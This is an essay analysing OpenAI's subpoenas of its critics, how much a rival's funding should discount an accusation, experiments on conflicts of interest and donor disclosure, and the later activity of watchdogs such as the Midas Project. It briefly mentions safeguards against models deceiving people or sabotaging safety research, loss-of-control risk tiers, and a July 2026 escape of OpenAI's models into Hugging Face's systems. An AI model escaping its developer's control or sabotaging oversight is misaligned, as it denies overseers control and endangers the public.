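With testimony, however, a payment from a competitor is a good reason for doubt. If a watchdog reports what an unnamed former employee said in private, readers have to trust that the conversation took place and that the watchdog has described it fairly. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* that a scientist's conflict of interest can be relevant to their claims, so pointing it out is not necessarily a fallacy. This may also be why unfair attacks work. According to research described in *Toward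 an experimental account of argumentation*, a personal attack can look reasonable because it resembles a legitimate challenge to someone relying on authority.

The accused company has an interest too, usually a larger one than the critic's. If OpenAI would deny a charge whether or not it was true, its denial is almost no evidence either way. Anyone who discounts a critic's word because of a possible link to Musk should discount OpenAI's word about itself at least as much.

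### A worked example

Some invented figures can show how large the discount should be. Suppose an AI developer is rumoured to have cut short the safety tests on a new model, and a well-informed reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rumour is true. An independent critic investigates. There is a 60 percent chance that the critic will publish an accusation if the rumour is true, and a 10 percent chance if it is false.

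Out of 1,000 hypothetical cases like this, the charge is true in 300, and the critic publishes it in 180 of those. The charge is false in the other 700, and the critic publishes it in 70 of those. Of the 250 published accusations, 180 are true, so a reader who sees one should be 72 percent confident that it is true.

A critic with a rival's backing is more eager to make an accusation and less careful about whether it is true. Suppose this critic considers 1,000 accusations, of which 300 are true, and publishes 90 percent of the true ones and 50 percent of the false ones. That is 270 true accusations and 350 false ones, so a reader should be only about 44 percent confident that a published accusation is true.

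That is a large discount, but the accusation still raises the reader's confidence from 30 percent to 44. If the critic were just as likely to publish a false charge as a true one, the reader's confidence would stay at 30 percent. It should fall below 30 only if the critic were more likely to publish a false charge than a true one, which seems unlikely. So learning that a rival paid for an accusation is a reason to believe it less, but usually not a reason to treat it as evidence that the company is innocent.

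Readers usually only suspect that a rival is involved. If they think there is a 20 percent chance of it, they should average the publication chances for the two kinds of critic, giving the independent kind four times the weight. The chance of publication is then 66 percent for a true charge and 18 percent for a false one, and readers should be about 61 percent confident that the charge is true. A company that persuades readers to hold this suspicion lowers their confidence by 11 points without saying anything about its safety tests. For a group like Ekō, which had publicly attacked Musk, a 5 percent suspicion would be more reasonable, and confidence would fall only to about 69 percent.

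OpenAI treated opposition to its restructuring as a reason to suspect a link to Musk, and the example gives this some support. Rival-backed critics are 20 percent of critics but make about 38 percent of the published accusations, since they publish more often. But this happens only because most independent critics in the example stay silent, which was not true of the restructuring.

The most important figure is the 50 percent chance that a rival-backed critic would publish a false charge. *Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie, 2024) summarises a theory of persuasion in which the threat of being checked, or a penalty for lying, can make people believable even when their interests conflict with their audience's. If fear of exposure lowered the 50 percent to 20, the reader should be about 66 percent confident in the charge, not far below the figure for an independent critic. OpenAI's critics had reason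 to fear exposure because they were accusing a rich company with good lawyers. But a front that plans to close after one campaign has little reputation to lose, so 50 percent may be too low for it.

Now suppose the critic publishes an internal email ordering staff to end the tests early, and experts authenticate it. If such an email is 20 times more likely to exist when the charge is true than when it is false, a reader who was 30 percent confident in the charge should become about 90 percent confident. It doesn't matter who found the email, because a rival can't create a genuine company email by funding a critic.

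### Selection and omission

A genuine document can mislead if someone has searched long enough for it. Suppose that any one folder of emails has a 20 percent chance of containing a message this damaging if the company is guilty, and a 1 percent chance if it is innocent. Finding such a message in a single folder opened at random favors guilt by 20 to 1, which should raise a reader's confidence from, say, 30 percent to about 90 percent. But if a rival pays people to search 50 folders, and the folders are independent of one another, they will almost certainly find such a message in a guilty company's files and have about a 40 percent chance of finding one in an innocent company's files. If the same reader knows only that this search found something, their confidence should rise from 30 percent to only about 52 percent.

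A damaging document is weaker evidence if the critic had to search 50 folders to find it. This applies to independent critics too, but a rival is more likely to pay for the search and to keep looking after the first 49 folders turn up nothing. Readers can better judge the evidence if they know how many documents the critic examined and how many pointed the other way. Musk's lawsuit gave his lawyers access to a great many of OpenAI's internal records, so a single embarrassing line from those records is weaker evidence than the same line in a short document that OpenAI had published itself.

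Omission is harder to measure. A critic can quote an email accurately and leave out the reply that explains it. The company often has the missing text and a strong motive to release it, as OpenAI did with Greg Brockman's notes, so omission is less dangerous when the accused company is rich and holds the records. But the company can also leave things out, and some of what it would need to publish may be confidential.

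Readers are less likely to notice when a critic leaves out other companies. A group could publish only true accusations against OpenAI, never mention xAI, and leave the public with the false impression that OpenAI was the more careless of the two. The Future of Life Institute's index is less open to this objection because it grades several developers by the same criteria, although whoever designs the criteria can still favour one developer.

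All of this can happen even when the critic is honest. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, citing work by Holman and Bruner, describes how industry money in medicine tends to go to researchers whose views already suit the funder. The researchers may be sincere, but their side gets more studies and more attention, and a consensus can form around a treatment that does little good. Funders can also pay to spread results they like. Drug companies often buy reprints of an article in bulk when a trial favours their product. In a 2010 study, reprints brought in 41 percent of *The Lancet*'s income but only 3 percent of the *BMJ*'s.

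The most realistic worry about the Anthropic investors who fund safety groups is probably that they can skew public criticism without telling a watchdog what to write. If they support people who already distrust OpenAI, and nobody pays for equally persistent work on Anthropic, the public will hear more about OpenAI's failures than about Anthropic's. Paying for the missing work on Anthropic would be a better remedy than discounting every accusation against OpenAI, since those accusations may all be true.

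### Experiments on conflicts of interest

People don't necessarily discount a claim by the right amount. Barnes and colleagues tested how much an attack on a scientist reduces belief in the scientist's claims, compared with an attack on the evidence. Their first experiment used 439 students from five American colleges. Each student read 24 short scientific claims on unfamiliar or made-up subjects, half of which served only to disguise the study's purpose. Of the other 12, six appeared alone and six came with some kind of attack. The students then rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose".

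In one of the claims, a scientist had found that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some students also read that the study had no control group. Others read that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for more than eight years.

The conflict of interest lowered support for the claims by 0.59 points on average, and the flaw in the research lowered it by 0.63. The second experiment repeated the test with 199 American adults from 39 states. Support fell by 0.83 points for the conflict and 0.57 for the flaw, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by how much the answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

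| What participants read about the research or the scientist | Students (439) | Adults (199) |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist fabricated data for this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist fabricated data for an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
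| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the participants had only the scientist's word for the claim. But a conflict of interest did as much damage as a serious flaw, which is more surprising. A study without a control group gives little reason to believe that a foot powder prevents cancer, whoever ran it, while a study run by a paid consultant may be a good one. People who react this strongly to a conflict can make serious mistakes when the evidence is good. For example, vaccines work even though medicine does have many conflicts of interest, and Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites claim that medicine is full of such conflicts.

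In a London School of Economics blog post, Barnes's team asked other researchers to repeat the result with different methods. A newer study, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), tested a related question that is closer to OpenAI's situation because the critic had the conflict of interest. Participants read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. In half of the articles, the critic had something to gain, such as a job at a company that sold weight-loss pills.

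A sample of 105 Australian students believed the original claim slightly more when the critic had an interest, rating their belief at 6.06 out of 10 compared with 5.67 when the critic had none (*d* = 0.21). The effect disappeared in two broader samples recruited online, one of 110 people from 22 countries and one of 105 Australians. The Australians recruited online also rated their trust in the critics. They trusted critics with an interest less, at 3.96 out of 10 compared with 4.95 (*d* = 0.40), but did not believe the original scientist any more as a result.

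If people react to AI companies in the same way, showing that Musk had paid a critic would hurt the critic's reputation without doing much to restore OpenAI's. But the two studies are hard to compare directly, because Barnes's participants read a sentence about the conflict, while van Antwerpen's had to notice it in a job title. In the second online sample, they answered only about 12 of 16 questions about conflicts correctly. Some of the conflicts were also mild, such as having proposed a competing theory. A company's public accusation that its critics serve a billionaire is much easier to notice.

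### Experiments on hidden funders

Research on political advertising is closer to the charge that a group is a front, because it often involves groups with bland names and unknown donors. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does it matter who's behind the curtain*, showed people an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group and told some of them about the group's donors. Those who learned who the donors were became more supportive of the attacked candidate. The experiment had 1,213 participants and used an advertisement from Missouri's 2010 Senate race, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013).

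Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that an attack from an unknown group works better than the same attack from an opposing candidate. This gives a candidate or a company a good reason to let someone else make an accusation. Naming the donors removed the advantage. Surprisingly, groups with small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with large ones, so an independent watchdog may not gain much by proving that it is funded by small donations.

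The five researchers from those two projects then jointly ran an experiment with 2,020 people recruited online. *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) tested versions of an advertisement in which an invented group, USA Forward, attacked an invented state senator, Mike Erickson. One version named the group's largest donors and how many millions they had given. Another said that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors". Others had a standard notice, an opposing candidate's name or no notice.

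Every version lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. He kept somewhat more votes when viewers saw the donors' names than when they read that the group kept its donors secret, but his result with the names was not clearly different from that with no notice. The sentence about secrecy barely helped him, and Dowling and colleagues suggest it may have been too subtle for most viewers.

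Secret funding seems to reduce support more when somebody points it out clearly. Wood (2022), in *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, asked 504 Americans to compare two candidates in a party primary. Some of them read that transparency advocates had given one candidate a grade of C because groups with anonymous donors supported her. These readers scored about 9 points lower on a measure of how likely they were to vote for her than people who had not seen the grades. In a second experiment with 1,490 people, discouraging such support rather than accepting it made a candidate about 6 points more likely to be chosen. Voters have to trust candidates with power for years, however, and people may care less about who pays a group that is only making an argument.

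A funder's name can also matter less when people have other information. Lesenyie showed 327 students at a large western public university advertisements about three real California ballot measures, some of which named major funders. Some of the students had first read a newspaper editorial that took the other side. The editorials changed opinions on all three measures, but naming the funders had small and inconsistent effects. The study used funders chosen for their credibility, so it tested whether a respected backer helps a campaign, not whether a disliked one hurts it. It still suggests that experiments with a single advertisement exaggerate how much funders' names matter in a real campaign, where people hear from both sides.

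People react much more strongly when they believe a group is fake. Lock and Seele used short descriptions of lobbying campaigns to compare how people respond to astroturfing and to real grassroots lobbying. People considered the astroturfing organisation barely trustworthy or authentic, and associated it with manipulation. Those who thought astroturfing was common trusted the organisation even less. The harm may also spread to other groups, since Walker and Le (2022) argue in *Poisoning the Well* that astroturfing damages trust in advocacy organisations.

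None of these experiments involved AI policy. Most participants were students or online volunteers who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar subject and answered immediately. A legislator considering SB 53 had staff, months of debate and arguments from both sides, so a remark about a group's donors should have had less influence. The researchers also usually presented the conflict or the funding as a fact, while OpenAI mostly raised a suspicion. A suspicion should have less effect, though nobody seems to have tested this in a similar dispute. The results are a better guide to how the public might react to a headline about Musk and a nonprofit than to how a regulator would treat the nonprofit's petition.

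### OpenAI's letter to the attorney general

OpenAI's 13-page letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered the California coalition's petition but mentioned Musk nearly twenty times. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who obtained the letter, thought it read more like a reply to Musk's lawsuit and presented independent critics as Musk's allies or tools.

OpenAI had a reason to discuss Musk with Bonta, since Musk's side had asked the state to force an auction of the assets he then bid for. Musk's interest was relevant to whether Bonta should grant that request, and to anything that depended on Musk's memory of private conversations with the other founders. On those points, telling Bonta that Musk stood to gain from OpenAI's failure was a fair reply.

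A link to Musk would not answer the coalition's complaint about control. In April, the coalition had written that OpenAI planned to end all of the nonprofit's control over its main work. OpenAI's letter called this wrong, although the public had understood the plan that way until the company changed it on 5 May. The useful part of OpenAI's answer was the new plan, which would let the nonprofit dismiss the new corporation's directors. Bonta could check that promise against the company's legal documents, and the promise would have answered the complaint equally well if Musk had written the complaint.

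Musk's motives also had no bearing on the price. OpenAI said the nonprofit would exchange its existing financial interests for "a substantial equity stake", but a substantial stake could still be far too small. Although Musk would have been glad to see OpenAI pay more, Bonta still needed a valuation to decide what the nonprofit should get.

The objection about the directors' duties still applied almost in full to the revised plan. The operating agreement then in force put OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that directors of the new corporation would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's power to dismiss those directors gave it some influence over them but did not change their legal duties. Not For Private Gain concluded that the revised plan still endangered five of the six legal safeguards it had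 identified. It based that conclusion on a comparison of the two structures, which Bonta could repeat without trusting the campaign.

One dispute in the letter did depend on whom to believe. In November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter supporting him. OpenAI accused the coalition of dismissing this as a "cash grab" and said there was "zero support" for the idea. A former employee who had signed told Lovely that OpenAI's claim was a lie, because staff had millions of dollars at stake in a share sale then under way. OpenAI's lawyers were paid to defend the company, and the former employee was anonymous and could be certain only of their own motives. Bonta could have confirmed the date of the share sale from company records, but he would have had to ask the hundreds of signers why they signed.

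## What the suspicion cost critics, and whether it silenced them

Some of OpenAI's critics lost money, time and possibly insurance because of its subpoenas, but the groups best known for receiving them went on criticising the company. It is much harder to tell whether other people kept quiet, because people who hold back lawful speech for fear of the consequences, known as a chilling effect, seldom announce it.

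OpenAI says it was only gathering evidence. Kwon, who had called the subpoenas routine, also stressed that OpenAI had not separately sued Encode or Calvin, according to The Decoder. A subpoena is much milder than a lawsuit. A group that loses a lawsuit may owe damages, and one that wins may still spend years in court, whereas Encode disposed of its subpoena with a written objection. OpenAI does not seem to have sued any of the seven groups for what they said. But a recipient has to find a lawyer before it knows how far the company will pursue the matter, and one of the worst effects came from insurers, whom OpenAI didn't control.

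### Legal bills and insurance

Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, told Field that complying with the subpoenas would be expensive because the groups would have to search their records extensively and write very detailed responses. Fighting the subpoenas in court, he said, would cost just as much. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

The groups that refused probably paid less than Grimmelmann feared, because objecting by letter is cheaper than complying or going to court. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had less room for such an expense, since a $20,000 bill would have taken more than a quarter of everything it received in 2024. None of the seven groups seems to have published what it spent.

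The subpoenas also took up the time of very small staffs. Calvin had to deal with OpenAI's demands while SB 53 was still being negotiated, and he told Goldman it was the "most stressful period of my professional life". His colleague Sunny Gandhi called it "terrifying" to have a company worth half a trillion dollars pursue them. Landymore reported that Johnston said it was "a bit scary" that OpenAI had his address and had sent someone there.

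The Midas Project's trouble getting insurance could outlast the lawsuit. After Johnston received the subpoenas, he tried to buy legal insurance for the group, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A watchdog needs such insurance because the companies it accuses may sue, and a small group could run out of money long before a judge decided whether its accusations were true. Johnston told Field that being uninsurable was "another way of constraining speech".

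Johnston's account is plausible, but there is some doubt about the cause. Only one insurer is known to have mentioned the dispute when refusing coverage, and he does not seem to have looked for this insurance before the subpoenas, so nobody knows what insurers would have told him then. A tiny group that publishes accusations against some of the world's richest companies is a bad risk even without subpoenas. Still, the one refusal that cited the dispute is good evidence that the subpoenas made the problem worse. OpenAI may not have foreseen this, and it had no obvious way to undo it, since dropping its demands would not have erased the news coverage that insurers had read.

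### Confidential sources

A subpoena can frighten off a watchdog's sources even if the watchdog never hands anything over. Johnston had spoken in confidence with former OpenAI employees, and nothing suggests that he gave OpenAI their names. But potential sources now know that the company asked for his records of such conversations. Even if Johnston promises not to publish a name, a judge could still order him to reveal it, and the legal protection for such conversations is uncertain.

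It is unknown whether any source has backed out. In the interviews that Field and Landymore report, Johnston describes what OpenAI demanded but doesn't say that people stopped talking to him. He might not know if they had, because a former employee who decides not to call him has no reason to tell him.

For current employees, losing their jobs is a more immediate fear. Koch (2026), writing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* on behalf of people who help AI whistleblowers, said that OpenAI's latest firings showed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. If fewer insiders approached watchdogs in 2026, the firings could explain much of the drop. The subpoenas would matter more to former employees, whom OpenAI could no longer fire.

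### The change of subject

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that the subpoenas drew attention away from the restructuring, since the public ends up reading about them and not about "what's really at stake". Advocates told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas could damage their credibility by making them appear tied to Musk. Each group had to spend some of its time with reporters denying those ties.

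The timing partly supports Bell's complaint. Calvin's thread spread widely on 10 October 2025, and Field's article appeared ten days later, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware were close to approving the restructuring. In those weeks, a reporter who called one of the critics was likely to ask about Musk, though the critic would rather have discussed what the nonprofit was owed.

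But the foundation's argument still reached the public. When the states approved the restructuring at the end of the month, Politico quoted Bell asking for fair valuation and independent governance of the nonprofit's assets, according to San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. The dispute over the subpoenas also gave reporters a reason to explain the restructuring to readers who would not otherwise have read about charity valuation. There is no sign that the attorneys general were distracted. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that they obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI, and calls the result a "substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

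Encode had the same worry as Bell. The press had already covered the subpoenas in September, but Calvin held back the detail about SB 53 until October. He told Goldman that he waited until Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want it "to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also provoked him by writing on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" the bill.

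Calvin's delay fits the idea of a chilling effect only loosely. He held back something true and important, but he did so because he feared for the bill, and he spoke as soon as it was safe. His silence also meant that the public did not know, while the governor was deciding whether to sign SB 53, that a company the bill would regulate had demanded a sponsor's private messages about it. Some people might have viewed OpenAI's suggested changes less favorably if they had known. Calvin evidently judged that a public fight was the greater risk, and since the bill became law, he may well have been right.

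### What the groups did next

At least four of the seven groups kept criticising OpenAI or campaigning for laws that would bind it. One of them, CANI, sponsored its ballot measure in December 2025, after OpenAI had pursued the group for most of a year.

The Midas Project became, if anything, more aggressive. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that in February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had taken effect the month before. The law lets a developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex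 without them.

OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested the model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Calvin then joined in on X, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Four months after his thread about the subpoena, he was publicly contradicting the company about whether it had obeyed the law, which is some evidence that Encode's softer tone towards OpenAI was not appeasement.

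*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project went further in September 2026 and alleged at least three violations that year. In May OpenAI had published a new framework for complying with the law. It promised to assess each model in four categories, including the risk of losing control of the model, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project pointed out did not cover loss of control.

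The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether his office was investigating the February complaint, and no finding against OpenAI on either complaint seems to have become public. Both accusations rest mainly on comparing OpenAI's published promises with its published safety reports. They show that Johnston was not intimidated, but not whether former employees were still willing to confide in him, because he did not need confidential sources to make them.

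The San Francisco Foundation also stayed in the dispute. In January 2026, Bell told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's nonprofit and company were "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles". By then, the foundation's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, had more than 60 member organisations. That July, two of its members called on the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, to step in (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

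Other critics of the restructuring were just as persistent. Not For Private Gain, whose first open letter Whitmer of LASST had helped to organise, followed its 2025 statement with a long report in September 2026. The report was critical but gave OpenAI credit where the evidence supported it, noting for example that the nonprofit's safety committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that the committee's chair had testified to meeting no resistance. A year after the restructuring, *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

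The subpoenas also brought the critics attention. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, responded to Calvin's thread by praising some of the company's safety work and condemning the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. According to thezvi, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics and was glad that Calvin had told them. Achiam's public dissent showed that the criticism had reached senior staff, a valuable audience for a group that wanted to influence OpenAI.

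Sympathy did not obviously bring in much money, however. The $490 from the joint appeal for the Midas Project and another subpoenaed group would not pay for many hours of a lawyer's time. Landymore reports that, by Johnston's account, insurance brokers refused his group because of the news coverage. A subpoenaed group that needed insurance or money from cautious donors therefore had a good reason to tell nobody about its subpoena.

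### Critics who may have stayed silent

Because groups had that reason for secrecy, the count of seven includes only those that chose to speak, and they are likely to be the ones with the least fear of OpenAI, the best lawyers or the most to gain from publicity. Their later activity shows that the subpoenas did not silence people who were already willing to fight the company in public, but it is little evidence of how the subpoenas affected a small charity that had considered joining them. If 30 groups would have criticised OpenAI in 2026 and the subpoenas deterred ten of them, the public would see 20 active critics and might easily conclude that nobody had been deterred.

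The size of EyesOnOpenAI is similarly weak evidence of whether the subpoenas silenced critics. Its membership had grown by January 2026, so the subpoenas can't have caused a mass departure. But nobody knows how many organisations would have joined if OpenAI had not subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation.

Alexander Oldham, who withdrew his ballot measures after OpenAI complained to the regulator, is the clearest known example of a critic who stopped, although he had little campaign to give up. Among charities, the most telling reaction came from Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a large health foundation. He was not an obvious opponent of OpenAI, which had brought him onto a commission that advised it on its charitable work. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas were "distressing", and he was troubled by the message they sent to other nonprofits.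 His worry about a chilling effect was informed, but he did not name any charity that had gone quiet.

No one seems to have published a survey of charities, donors or former employees on whether OpenAI's subpoenas changed what they said or whom they helped. Court rulings don't measure this either, because judges can protect a group's records without knowing how many people a demand for them has deterred.

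A simple count of critics before and after August 2025 would be misleading, because the restructuring ended that October. Many organisations had criticised OpenAI solely because they wanted to stop or change the restructuring, and they would have moved on even without a subpoena. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 then gave people a new reason to criticise the company, which could hide any earlier decline. A better study would compare OpenAI with developers that had not subpoenaed their critics, and would look at groups and former employees speaking up for the first time, who are the most likely to be put off. Researchers could also ask such people in confidence why they had or hadn't spoken, though some would probably exaggerate their fear and others would be embarrassed to admit it.

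Such a study would also have to establish why a charity says nothing about OpenAI. The charity may be afraid of a subpoena, but it may also want a grant from OpenAI's nonprofit, or have no opinion about AI. In December 2025 the nonprofit gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, about $195,000 each on average. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* adds another $9.5 million in grants and promises a further $50 million for 2026.

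The Chronicle found one grantee that did not keep quiet. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, was selected for $450,000 from the fund. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities. He planned to keep PICO active in the coalition and continue pressing OpenAI's nonprofit to give away more.
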